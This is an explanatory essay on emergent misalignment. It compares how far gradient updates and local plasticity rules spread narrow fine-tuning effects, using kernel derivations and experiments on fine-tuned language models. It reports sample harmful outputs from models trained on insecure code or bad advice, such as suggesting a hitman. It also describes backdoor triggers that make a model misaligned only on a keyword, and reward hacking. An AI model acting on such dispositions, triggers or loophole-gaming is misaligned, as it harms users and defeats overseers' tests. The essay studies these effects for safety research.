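# Whether global gradient updates spread narrow training effects further than local synaptic plasticity

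## The claim, and the three meanings of local

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after further training on a small set of flawed or harmful examples. Betley and colleagues came across it when they trained finished models on programming answers with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they also began to give toxic responses to general prompts. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, whose team studies the effect, mentions models that suggested stealing cargo from ships and put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party.

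A programmer who picks up a bad habit at work seems to be a different case. If their colleagues never check user input, they may stop checking it too, and their code gets worse, but nobody expects them to start recommending theft. That assumption needs its own evidence, since people may be less compartmentalised than it implies, but the contrast is sharp enough to call for an explanation. One proposal attributes it to how the two systems learn. The standard training method for neural networks adjusts all of a model's shared connections to reduce a single error, whereas a brain changes its connections locally.

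### How networks and brains change their connections

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit drives activity in the next. During training, a program gives the network an input and computes an error, a number that grows as the network's output diverges from the output the trainers want. Backpropagation computes how a small change to each weight in the network would change the error. A gradient update then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and narrow fine-tuning uses examples from one small domain, such as insecure code.

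The connections in a brain are synapses, and a synaptic plasticity rule describes how a synapse's strength changes with the signals around it. The classic example is Hebbian plasticity, a local rule in which a synapse grows stronger when the two neurons it joins are active together. *Spike-based local synaptic plasticity* (2022), a survey, defines a rule as local if everything a synapse uses to update its strength is present at the synapse at that moment and comes from the two neurons it joins. Some models add a "third factor", a signal that reaches the synapse from elsewhere. Reward is the usual example. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (Bredenberg and Savin, 2023) accepts a broadcast reward signal as compatible with locality, since chemicals such as dopamine carry information about reward diffusely through the brain.

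Backpropagation fails this test, and Bredenberg and Savin show why with a network small enough to work through by hand. Input signals s_j reach a layer of units through weights W_ij. Each unit i responds with some function f of its total input, and the responses reach a single output o through a second set of weights, V_i. If the wanted output is ô and the error is half the squared difference between ô and o, the gradient update for one of the early weights is

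ΔW_ij = λ × (ô − o) × V_i × f′_i × s_j

Here λ is a small step size, ô − o is the shortfall at the output, f′_i measures how responsive unit i is at that moment, and s_j is the incoming signal. A synapse could plausibly have access to all of these if some pathway delivers the shortfall. It is harder to explain how the synapse would have access to V_i, the strength of a different connection further along. Bredenberg and Savin know of no evidence that brains share such strengths between the forward pathway and a feedback pathway. This difficulty is known as the weight transport problem. In a deeper network, V_i becomes a sum over all the routes from unit i to the output, and each term depends on the weights along its route.

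That awkward factor is useful. Synapses in the cortex sit inside many-layered networks, and Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues write in *Backpropagation and the brain* that it is difficult to determine how a change to one of these synapses affects behaviour. Backpropagation uses the factor to solve this problem in artificial networks.

### The claim in its strongest form

A clear version of the argument comes from an informal online exchange about whether to trust language models' reports on their own workings. On this view, a neuron in a brain adjusts only to signals from neurons one step away, or perhaps a few, and anything more distant affects it only through those neighbours. Neighbouring neurons therefore settle into a rough equilibrium in which they predict one another fairly well. When a surprise disturbs the equilibrium, the nearest neurons change first. If the surprise recurs, the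 next ones out adjust to their neighbours' new signals, and the correction spreads further with each repetition. A rare and unimportant event therefore changes only nearby neurons, so an unhelpful pattern of thought far upstream of an occasional mistake can last a lifetime.

Backpropagation leaves no such slack. Every update reaches every layer, and every weight that contributed to the error moves.

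This argument would explain emergent misalignment if some activity deep in a language model influences how helpful or harmful its answers are on any subject. Each insecure-code example would then change the weights behind that activity as well as the weights that deal with code, so answers on every other subject would change too. The programmer's lesson, by contrast, changes only the circuits for programming.

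In one of several objections raised in the exchange, a participant imagined a person who makes a harmless joke and gets frowns in return, and asked how anyone's deeper beliefs and desires ever change if the lesson touches only the shallow end of the chain. The defender answered that they do change, but slowly. This answer seems doubtful, because it implies that distant circuits in a brain need more experience than the deep layers of a language model. That would make backpropagation the better learning method, yet people appear to learn from much less data than language models do.

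The defender replied that people have other ways to carry a lesson inward. Attention can hold an important event in mind long enough for memory to store it, and repeated recall then spreads the change to other regions of the brain. Attention also brings distant patterns of thought into contact with each other. This is a reasonable answer to the puzzle about data, but it weakens the original claim. If a lesson that a person dwells on can travel a long way after a single occurrence, local updating keeps a lesson contained only when it is both rare and forgettable. The programmer's bad habit at work is not rare, since it is repeated every day for years, and by the defender's own account repetition moves a correction upstream.

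Some explanations of human data efficiency do not involve locality. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* attributes it to very large networks that learn at very high rates from small, diverse and heavily filtered data. If something like that is right, the comparison of data needs is weak evidence for either side of the dispute.

Another participant pointed, from memory, to continual learning, the study of how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones. Many methods in that field make updates sparse or assign units to topics, so that each update changes only the relevant part of the network. The participant took this as support for the claim, because it suggests that updating everything does damage. The methods do suggest that, but they also suggest a different remedy, which is to keep backpropagation and restrict which weights an update can change.

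The phrase "one step away" needs some care because backpropagation also passes its signals one step at a time, with each layer receiving its error signal from the layer after it. Similarly, competing companies in a supply chain deal only with their neighbours, and prices carry information along the chain. Backpropagation is distinctive because the signal passes through the whole chain of layers before the weights change, and it is used to calculate exactly how much each weight contributed to the error.

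### Three things called local

The argument starts from the signals available to a neuron and ends with a person's behaviour, and the meaning of "local" changes along the way. A learning rule can be local in the information it uses, if every signal in the update is available at the connection. An update can be local in the weights it changes, if there are few of them. Training can also be local in its effect on behaviour, if a lesson in one domain leaves conduct in other domains unchanged. The case against backpropagation begins with the first sense, while emergent misalignment is a failure of locality in the third.

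A measure of the range of behaviour makes the gap easier to see. Define spread as

spread = (change in behaviour on untrained inputs) ÷ (change in behaviour on the trained inputs)

Suppose narrow fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful answers by 60 percentage points on the subject of the training and by 15 points on other subjects. The spread is 15/60, or 0.25. A spread of zero means the rate on other subjects did not change, and a negative spread means it moved in the opposite direction. The spread depends on which untrained inputs the tester picks, so a single average can hide a lot of variation.

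The division matters when comparing learning rules. After a thousand examples, a rule that learns slowly will have changed little on other subjects, but it will also have changed little on the trained subject. Unless the comparison allows for this, a rule that learns badly enough will appear to limit spread. Spread can also be useful, because a learner without it would have to learn each situation separately. Researchers call it transfer when learning one thing helps with another, and interference when learning one thing harms something learned earlier.

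Suppose a network has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its learning rule changes each weight by that weight's input times c, where c is the step size times the error and is broadcast to both connections. Every signal in this rule is available at the connection being changed.

| Train on | Test on | Weights that change | Change on trained input | Change on test input | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
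| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | both | 2c | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | one | c | c | 1 |

When both weights change, nothing spreads to the test input because their effects on it cancel, but when only one changes, the whole lesson carries over because the test input uses that weight. The rule and its information are the same in the two lines, so local information doesn't determine how many weights change or how far the behaviour changes. The number of weights that change doesn't determine the behaviour either.

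An equally simple network gives the opposite combination. Each of the two inputs has its own intermediate unit, with fixed weights v₁ and v₂ from those units to the output. When the network is trained on (1, 0) with backpropagation, the update to w₁ contains v₁, the weight of another connection, so it uses nonlocal information. But only w₁ changes, and the output for (0, 1) stays the same.

These are toys, but the same point holds for a rule that neuroscientists take seriously. Bredenberg and Savin work through REINFORCE, a learning method in which each unit's response includes some random noise. After each trial the network receives one reward R, and the weights change by

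ΔW_ij = λ × R × (noise in unit i) × f′_i × s_j

If a unit fires a little more than usual and the reward is high, the connections from its active inputs grow stronger. The update uses the activity on either side of the connection and a single reward signal broadcast to every synapse, and it no longer depends on the output weight V_i. Averaged over many trials, the update exactly equals the gradient of the expected reward. For small steps, its average effect on any untrained input is therefore the same as that of a gradient update with the same objective. But updates vary so much from trial to trial that REINFORCE needs far more data than backpropagation, and the problem grows with the number of neurons. This noise could also disturb other behaviour, which would make spread worse.

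REINFORCE may be a poor model of the brain for that reason, and other local rules depart from the gradient in ways that could matter. But IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a result in which almost any circuit where signals from one pathway modify synapses in another can implement gradient descent without explicitly computing a gradient. So brains could follow a gradient without running backpropagation.

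Another gap in the argument is that it concerns distance in wiring from where an error arises, while emergent misalignment concerns distance in subject matter. Wiring distance can stand in for subject distance only if the circuits far upstream are the ones that many behaviours share. That is plausible for something like a general disposition to be helpful, but less plausible as a rule, since almost everything a person does passes through the last stages before speech or movement, which are close to the output.

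### Four candidate causes

A person and a language model differ in much more than their learning rules, so we cannot conclude that backpropagation causes the contrast between the programmer and the model. At least four differences could produce this contrast, and we would expect a different result from each if the other three stayed fixed.

If the learning rule is responsible, two copies of one network with the same starting weights and the same examples should show different amounts of spread when one uses gradient updates and the other uses a local plasticity rule. The copies must be compared at equal performance on the trained examples. Scott and Frank's *Beyond gradients* gives some reason to think that the form of an update can matter. It splits each update into a factor that depends on the input side of a connection and one that depends on the output side. Making either factor orthogonal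 across two examples (with no overlap, as with the vectors in the first line of the table) removes the interference between them, though the demonstrations use toy tasks. In language models, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule and found no strong runs that kept better broad alignment at a similar or lower training error. Changing the schedule is much milder than changing the learning rule, so the rule could still affect spread.

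Shared representations are the second candidate. A representation is the pattern of activity with which a network or brain encodes an input, and a shared one serves many different inputs or behaviours. If sharing drives the effect, training effects should spread more when trained and untrained inputs overlap more, even if the learning rule stays the same. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the fine-tuning data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers afterwards, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. All 12 used gradient updates, so the learning rule cannot explain why some prompts drew more harmful answers than others, though it could still affect the overall level of harm.

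People and models might instead differ in context gating, where a signal of the current situation decides which units are active or which connections can change. The programmer learns the habit in an office, among particular people, and the brain may store it with those surroundings. If models generalize more widely because they lack such a gate, adding one should reduce the spread even if the model still learns by backpropagation, and the bad behaviour should return when the training context does. Replacing backpropagation with a local rule, without adding a gate, should leave the spread about the same.

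The training data could also explain the spread. If it does, the same model under the same learning rule should show more or less spread depending on the examples. Betley and colleagues saw no such broad effect when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. Li and colleagues changed only the format, rewriting advice as code and code as advice, and the code versions produced 52.5% less emergent misalignment on average. The programmer's experience also includes deadlines, colleagues and plenty of ordinary decent behaviour in the same week, which all suggest that the habit is narrow, whereas a dataset of only insecure answers fits a narrow lesson and a broad one equally well.

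Holding three of these fixed is hard. A network that learns by a local rule from the start will build different representations from one that learns by backpropagation, so any difference in spread could come from the rule or from the representations. Using the local rule only to fine-tune a finished model avoids that problem, but the rule then works on representations that backpropagation built, which no brain does.

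## Calculating how far one weight update spreads

If an update is small enough, we can calculate its spread from the network's activity before the update and the signal the learning rule uses, without running an experiment. The calculation is easiest with one layer of trainable weights, where the learning rule is local but the spread can still be large.

### One layer and a local rule

Suppose a network has a set of intermediate units whose responses are fixed. On input x, unit j has activity s_j(x), and the output is the weighted sum o(x) = Σ_j w_j s_j(x). The delta rule, one of the oldest error-correcting rules, changes each weight by

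Δw_j = λ × e × s_j(x)

where λ is the step size and e is the error, the wanted output minus the actual one. The two-weight network in the previous section used the same rule, which is local with one broadcast signal. It is also exactly the gradient update for squared error, because with no hidden weights to train there is nothing for backpropagation to add.

Now give the network a different input, x′. Its output has changed by

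Δo(x′) = Σ_j Δw_j s_j(x′) = λ × e × Σ_j s_j(x) s_j(x′)

The last sum is the overlap, or dot product, of the two activity patterns. On the trained input the same formula gives λ × e × Σ_j s_j(x)². Dividing one by the other,

spread = Σ_j s_j(x) s_j(x′) ÷ Σ_j s_j(x)²

The step size and the error cancel. *Learning in PDP Models*, a textbook chapter on early neural-network models, derives the same dependence on overlap and notes that the effect on the second input can be helpful or harmful.

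With random binary codes, an update spreads further when inputs share more of their active units. If each input switches on a random 50 of 1,000 units, two inputs x and x′ share an average of 2.5 of their 50 active units, so the average spread is 5%. If each input switches on 500 units instead, they share 250 on average and the average spread is 50%. The learning rule and the information at each connection are the same in both cases. The spread for individual pairs varies around these averages by about 3 percentage points in the sparse code and less than 2 in the dense one.

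These figures are for one example. Narrow fine-tuning uses thousands, often with errors that all push the same way, and then small overlaps add up. Suppose n examples with random codes all call for the same increase in the output, and let r be the average spread for a single example. Each untrained input receives n small contributions. Each trained input receives its own full contribution plus n − 1 small ones, so

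spread after n examples = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 5%, the spread is 51% after 20 examples and 84% after 100. Sparse activity therefore limits the spread well for a single example but poorly for a long series of examples that all call for an increase. If half the examples called for a decrease, the effects on untrained inputs would mostly cancel, which is one way the training data could matter more than the learning rule.

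### The effective kernel of a deep network

A deep network has trainable weights in every layer, and this is where learning rules differ. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, extend the calculation to a whole family of rules. In each of them, the weight from unit j to unit i in the next layer changes by

Δw_ij = λ × e × b_i(x) × s_j(x)

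where b_i(x) is whatever signal the rule supplies at the receiving unit. Backpropagation supplies the true gradient signal g_i(x), which says how much the output would change if unit i received slightly more input. In the small network of the previous section this was V_i × f′_i. The other rules supply a substitute.

Whatever signal produced the change, its effect on x′ depends on how the network really works. A change to w_ij alters the input to unit i by that change times s_j(x′), and the output then responds in proportion to the true signal g_i(x′). Adding up over all the connections in a layer separates the result into two factors, and adding up over layers gives the effective kernel:

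K(x′, x) = Σ over layers [Σ_j s_j(x′) s_j(x)] × [Σ_i g_i(x′) b_i(x)]

The spread is K(x′, x) ÷ K(x, x).

The first factor is the overlap from the one-layer case, measured on the sending side of the connections. It indicates whether the changed weights carry any activity when x′ comes in. The second factor is the agreement between the true gradient signal for x′ and the signal the rule used for x. If it is zero, even large weight changes in that layer have no net effect on the answer to x′. A layer contributes only if both factors are nonzero. All the rules here use the delta rule in the output layer, so the second factor is 1 there.

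| Method | Signal b at a hidden unit |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | The true gradient signal, passed back through the current forward weights |
| Feedback alignment | A similar signal, passed back through separate weights that never change |
| Direct feedback alignment | A fixed random number for that unit, times the unit's responsiveness |
| Error-modulated Hebbian learning | The unit's own activity, times the error |
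| Gated linear network | The true gradient signal, with fixed gates in place of the unit's responsiveness |

Feedback alignment avoids the weight transport problem but still needs a second pathway to carry signals backwards. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error directly to every hidden unit instead of passing it back layer by layer. The Hebbian rule is the most local of these rules. Its update multiplies the activities on the two sides of the connection by the square of a broadcast error.

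Unlike the others, the gated linear network changes the network itself and keeps the nonlocal information. The input selects fixed gates that determine which units pass on their signals, but training still sends errors back through the exact forward weights, so the method is closer to context gating than to a local plasticity rule.

The two factors also explain why a gradient update in a nonlinear network can stay fairly contained. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) studies the absolute value of spread. In a network with one hidden layer, where only the weights into that layer change, this value is roughly the overlap of the inputs times the share of the units active on x that are also active on x′. In a linear network, it depends only on the overlap of the inputs. On two synthetic datasets, the effect of an update fell steadily with distance from the trained point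 in nonlinear networks, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.92. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were −0.48 and −0.14. Both kinds of network learned by backpropagation, so updating every weight does not by itself make an update spread evenly over all inputs.

### Two unrelated inputs in a wide random network

One case is simple enough to work out by hand for all of these rules. The network is very wide, with random weights and ReLU units, which output their total input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The two inputs have the same length and are orthogonal, meaning their overlap is zero. Training hardly changes the hidden activity.

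Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, give the formulas. If two patterns have similarity u, where 1 means identical and 0 means orthogonal, then after one more layer of random ReLUs the similarity of the activity is

κ₁(u) = [u × (π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] ÷ π

A second function gives the share of units active on one input that are also active on the other:

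κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u) ÷ π

Both equal 1 for identical inputs. For orthogonal ones, κ₁(0) = 1/π, or about 0.318, and κ₀(0) = 1/2.

In a network with one hidden layer where only the output weights learn, the effective kernel is the similarity of the hidden activity. This similarity is 0.318 between the two inputs and 1 between the trained input and itself, so the spread is 0.318.

Backpropagation also changes the weights from the input to the hidden layer. Their contribution is the input similarity times the gradient agreement, which is 0 × 1/2 = 0 for x′ and 1 × 1 = 1 for the trained input x. The totals are now 0.318 for x′ and 2 for x, so the spread falls to 0.318/2 = 0.159. The extra updates improve the answer on x without affecting the answer on x′, so for the same change on x, backpropagation spreads half as much to x′.

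With two hidden layers, the similarity of the activity grows from 0 at the input to 0.318 and then to κ₁(0.318) = 0.494. Training only the output weights now gives a spread of 0.494. Under backpropagation the contributions for x′ are

- output weights: 0.494 × 1 = 0.494
- weights between the hidden layers: 0.318 × κ₀(0.318) = 0.318 × 0.603 = 0.192
- weights from the input: 0

The sum is 0.686. For x each of the three layers contributes 1, so the spread is 0.686 ÷ 3, or 0.229.

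Bordelon and Pehlevan's table of static kernels gives the same answers. Its entry for backpropagation is this sum over layers, with the gradient agreement built up by one factor of κ₀ for each layer on the way back. For one hidden layer the sum reduces to κ₁(u) + u × κ₀(u), a formula that *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) also uses in its experiments. The table covers the other rules too:

| What learns, and how | Spread, one hidden layer | Spread, two hidden layers |
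|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Error-modulated Hebbian learning | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Feedback alignment, feedback weights unrelated to the forward weights | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Feedback alignment, correlation of 0.5 with the initial forward weights | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Backpropagation | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Gated linear network | 0 | 0 |

Three of the rules reduce to output-layer training because their signals at the hidden units are unrelated to the true gradient signals. Across a wide layer, the products g_i(x′) × b_i(x) are as often positive as negative and average to zero. The hidden weights change, but the output responds only to the changes in the last layer. When the feedback weights partly match the forward ones, the signals keep a fraction of their agreement with the true gradient signals at each step back from the output, so the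 half-correlated version falls in between. A gated linear network's kernel is proportional to the overlap of the raw inputs, so it is zero for orthogonal inputs.

In this setting, contrary to the claim, backpropagation spreads an update's effects less than rules that need less information. Each random ReLU layer makes unrelated inputs more similar, and the simpler rules can learn only in the layer where the two inputs look most alike. Backpropagation moves part of the learning to lower layers, where the inputs are still distinct.

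With one hidden layer, backpropagation in this limit spreads no further than output-layer training for any two inputs at a right angle or closer, whatever the activation function. Bietti and Bach write the similarity of the hidden activity as a sum of powers of u with non-negative coefficients, κ(u) = Σ_i a_i² u^i. Training the input weights as well multiplies the coefficient of u^i by 1 + i. This gives relatively more weight to the higher powers, which are smaller when u is between 0 and 1. For ReLUs and a similarity of 0.5, the figures are 0.47 for backpropagation and 0.61 for output-layer training.

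The table also doesn't show that biologically motivated rules must spread updates further than backpropagation does. *How to Train Your Wide Neural Network Without Backprop* (Boopathy and Fiete, 2021) proved that certain rules that never tune their feedback weights are equivalent to backpropagation in infinitely wide networks, so their updates would spread exactly as far there. One-sided data also narrows the gap between the rules, much as it did for binary codes. After an update on 20 mutually orthogonal examples with equal errors, the one-hidden-layer figures rise from 0.16 to 0.79 for backpropagation and from 0.32 to 0.90 for output-layer training.

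### What the calculation leaves out

The positive spread between orthogonal inputs depends on activity that is never negative. If two inputs produce unrelated patterns, their expected overlap comes entirely from mean activity, and the spread is the squared mean divided by the mean square. For a binary code with a fraction p of units on, that is p² ÷ p, or p. For random ReLUs it is 1/π. Tanh units are positive as often as negative, so their mean activity is zero, and so is the spread between orthogonal inputs under every rule in the table. Firing rates in a brain cannot go below zero, so the ReLU case is more relevant, but much sparser activity would reduce the spread, and recordings are needed to determine how sparse activity in real brains is.

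Random weights are a larger problem, because a language model has already had extensive training before narrow fine-tuning, and that training built the representations on which the update acts. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) found that updates in classifiers begin to affect related inputs more than unrelated ones very early in training, long before accuracy levels off. He and Su used the effects of updates to sort images into categories, and found that trained weights gave better similarity measures than random ones. So the random-network figures may stop applying soon after training begins.

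The calculation also assumes that hidden activity stays constant while the network learns. With feature learning, this activity changes during training, which could restore the claim that backpropagation spreads training effects further. If two inputs require the same output, a gradient update can make their hidden patterns more alike, even if the inputs have nothing in common. Later training on one input would then affect the other through their shared representation. A learning rule that shapes hidden layers using only the statistics of the input would not create that link.

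Bordelon and Pehlevan solve a model that shows this happening. It is a wide linear network with one hidden layer, trained on orthogonal inputs. Take two inputs with equal targets. At the start, their hidden patterns have no overlap and the spread between them is zero. Now set the strength of feature learning so that backpropagation doubles the hidden similarity along the direction that matters for the task. At the end of training, the formulas give these values for one further small update:

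| Rule used throughout | K between the two inputs | K of one input with itself | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-modulated Hebbian learning | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Backpropagation | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| Feedback alignment, unrelated feedback weights | 0.59 | 2.18 | 0.27 |

Under the Hebbian rule, the equations separate into one set per input. The hidden activity for each input grows, but no overlap forms between them. Backpropagation does create an overlap, which the claim requires. The global error makes the hidden activity for two unrelated inputs more similar because the inputs play the same role in the task.

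The last row complicates that reading, because feedback alignment does not need weight transport yet produces the largest spread of the three. It also leaves less of the learning to the input weights, where the two inputs remain distinct. The same pattern appeared in a ReLU network that Bordelon and Pehlevan trained on ten random vectors. Feedback alignment started with the kernel least matched to the task and finished with a better match than backpropagation. Whether task errors reshape the hidden layers seems to matter more than whether the learning rule has the information needed to compute the gradient exactly. However, a calculation with two inputs and a linear network is weak evidence for a general conclusion, and simulations of trained networks are a better test.

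Feature learning can also reduce spread. If the two inputs had required opposite answers, backpropagation's spread would have been −0.14 under the same equations, meaning that raising one output lowers the other. For language models, the claim therefore depends on whether earlier training gave insecure code and harmful advice similar hidden-layer representations, and whether a local rule would have made those representations less similar.

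### When spread helps and when it harms

The effective kernel gives the size and direction of a change in output. It doesn't say whether the change is welcome. For that, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn Without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, compare the gradients of the error on two examples. Let L_i be the error measure on example i and ∇L_i the list of its slopes with respect to every weight. They define

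transfer: ∇L_i · ∇L_j > 0

interference: ∇L_i · ∇L_j < 0

A small gradient update on one example also reduces the error on another if the dot product of their loss gradients is positive, and increases it if the dot product is negative. For squared error and a single output, this dot product equals e_i × e_j × K(x_i, x_j), where K is the kernel and e_i and e_j are the shortfalls (target minus output) on the two examples. A positive kernel therefore produces transfer when both outputs are too low, and interference when one is too low and the other too high.

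Riemer and colleagues connect this to weight sharing. Examples that use separate weights can neither interfere with nor help each other. Any remedy that simply reduces overlap has this drawback, in brains as well as in networks. They keep gradient training but add a reward for positive dot products between the gradients of different examples, so that the network shares weights between examples whose gradients align and separates them where the gradients conflict.

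These definitions have two limits when applied to emergent misalignment. First, they assume both examples use gradient updates. Under other rules the effective kernel need not be symmetric, so learning A could help with B while learning B harms A. Second, they can miss damage to behaviour that is already good. If the error on example j is zero, its gradient is zero, so the dot product shows neither transfer nor interference. An update on example i can still move the output on j away from the right answer, and for squared error the damage grows with the square of the movement. A well-behaved model is close to this situation on most subjects before narrow fine-tuning starts, so a near-zero dot product with its good answers would be weak evidence of safety.

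A more informative calculation uses a harmful answer as the second example and estimates whether training on insecure code would make that answer more likely. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did this for two language models in *Follow the Gradient*, using a compressed version of the gradient from the last four blocks of layers. Their score has the same form as the effective kernel under backpropagation, which multiplies the activity match by the error match in each layer and sums the products over layers. They compared 6,000 insecure programming examples with 6,000 matched secure ones, scoring each by its average similarity to harmful answers the model had given to questions unrelated to code.

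A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. So gradients can connect narrow training to harmful answers on distant subjects, though the link in Qwen was weak. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in activity alone. Training and test prompts with more overlapping activity also shifted in more similar ways.

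These two figures come from models already trained on insecure code, and that training may have created some of the overlap. So the figures alone cannot show how much of the later harm the original models' gradients would have predicted. Both models also learned by backpropagation. To test the effect of the learning rule, one would compute the same sum in the original model, then replace the error-side signal for the code examples with the one a local rule would use, leaving the activity unchanged.

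## Measuring spread in fine-tuned language models

The effective kernel describes one small update, but narrow fine-tuning makes hundreds of successive updates, and the model's hidden activity changes as it trains. Researchers therefore measure how far the effects spread in practice by fine-tuning a model and checking its answers.

### How the measurement works

The experimenter needs two sets of training examples from one domain, one with the bad behaviour and one without it, and a list of questions from outside that domain. The experimenter fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each set. Both copies and the original then answer the questions, usually many times each, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Another language model scores every answer from 0 (completely misaligned with human values) to 100.

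A fine-tuned model can also score badly because training has damaged it and it produces nonsense, so the judge scores coherence too. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows the usual rule, which counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that when many answers become incoherent, the misalignment rate describes only the coherent ones, which may not be typical.

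Most papers then summarise each model by the share of misaligned answers it gives to a short list of questions. This share is only the numerator of the spread, and measuring the denominator requires a separate test on new examples from the training domain.

### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, give enough figures to estimate both the trained effect and its spread. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests that never mentioned security, each answered with code that had a security hole but no comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, which the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world,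 while the original gave none. One fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband.

That makes the spread about 20/80, or 0.25. This figure is rough because insecure code and murderous advice are different behaviours, and a percentage point of one may not equal a percentage point of the other.

GPT-4.1, a later model, gave misaligned answers about half the time, while GPT-3.5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so less often than GPT-4o. The effects of training could spread further in more capable models, or those models could have learned the insecure coding more thoroughly, and the rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

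Betley and colleagues ran several controls, and each one removes a possible explanation:

- **Secure code.** Models trained in the same way on code without security holes did not become broadly misaligned, so further training on code is not enough to cause the effect. The match is looser than it sounds, however. Domingues and colleagues found that the secure and insecure datasets share less than 5% of their prompts.
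- **Insecure code on request.** Here the answers were the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. These models did not become broadly misaligned either. The insecure code itself therefore can't be the whole cause, since the model learned to produce it in both cases. Betley and colleagues suspect that what matters is the intent the examples imply.
- **Jailbreak training.** Some models learned to comply with harmful requests. They complied, but showed no comparable misalignment on ordinary questions, whereas the insecure-code models mostly went on refusing harmful requests. So the effect isn't simply a loss of the habit of refusing.
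- **Number sequences.** The training data contained no code, only lists of numbers from a copy of GPT-4o with an instruction to be evil. The researchers removed the instruction before training, but numbers with bad associations, such as 666, appeared often. Models trained on these lists became misaligned too. Lists from GPT-4o without the instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no effect, which rules out the number format as the cause.
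- **Backdoor triggers.** Fine-tuning can also produce a model that is misaligned only when a particular word appears in the request. General damage to the weights cannot explain this, because the same weights give normal answers when the word is missing. It also means that a model can pass the standard questions and still be misaligned.

The researchers also found that the effect does not depend on the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When they fine-tuned a base model, which has not had that training, it too became misaligned. The base model answered everything in code, so they had to place each question inside a small web program. They also raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 to avoid counting answers whose only fault was more insecure code.

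Copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, were trained on either secure or insecure code. The two groups differed in their coding before step 40, but their tendency to give misaligned answers separated only after about step 40, and it kept growing in the insecure copies. A test at step 30 would have found a bad coding habit with little spread. This fits the earlier calculation for one-sided data, in which small overlaps accumulate over many examples, though other explanations are possible. Stopping training early is a limited remedy because the coding was still improving when the misalignment appeared.

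### Bad advice and reward hacking

Insecure code is an awkward dataset for measuring spread because models trained on it often answer ordinary questions incoherently. Turner, Soligo and colleagues replaced it with bad advice in plain English on medicine, financial risk and extreme sports. In one example, the assistant tells a whitewater kayaker that a helmet and life jacket aren't strictly necessary. According to Betley and colleagues, these datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. Misalignment appeared in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, even when training changed only one rank-1 adapter. The rate rose with model size in every family except Gemma.

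Domingues and colleagues found no such relationship with size when they trained eight open models on 13 datasets under one procedure. They tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items. For each dataset they left out any item from the training domain. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. Some behaviours were already common before fine-tuning, so they measured each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

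shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rises from 50% to 70% of answers has a shift of 0.4. The table gives each model's average shift over behaviours and datasets, and the change in its share of coherent answers.

| Model | Average shift | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 |
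| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 |

The shifts in the control models were close to zero, so the test prompts were not producing the bad behaviour by themselves. The top figure probably overstates the misalignment, because Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, and a less competent model can give worse answers without any change in its disposition.

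The result at the bottom of the table is harder to interpret. The adapters in Qwen3.8-27B trained normally and were active during the tests, yet its misalignment rate rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual architecture may be responsible. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, which is how language models usually combine information from different words, and the adapters did not change the equivalent components in the other 48. If so, restricting which weights an update can reach may have kept the misalignment from spreading, but it may also have kept the model from learning the bad behaviour at all.

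Models can also become misaligned without any examples of harmful answers, through training that involves reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to get a high score without doing the intended task. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on reward hacks in harmless tasks, and MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. Domingues and colleagues list both among the ways to produce emergent misalignment.

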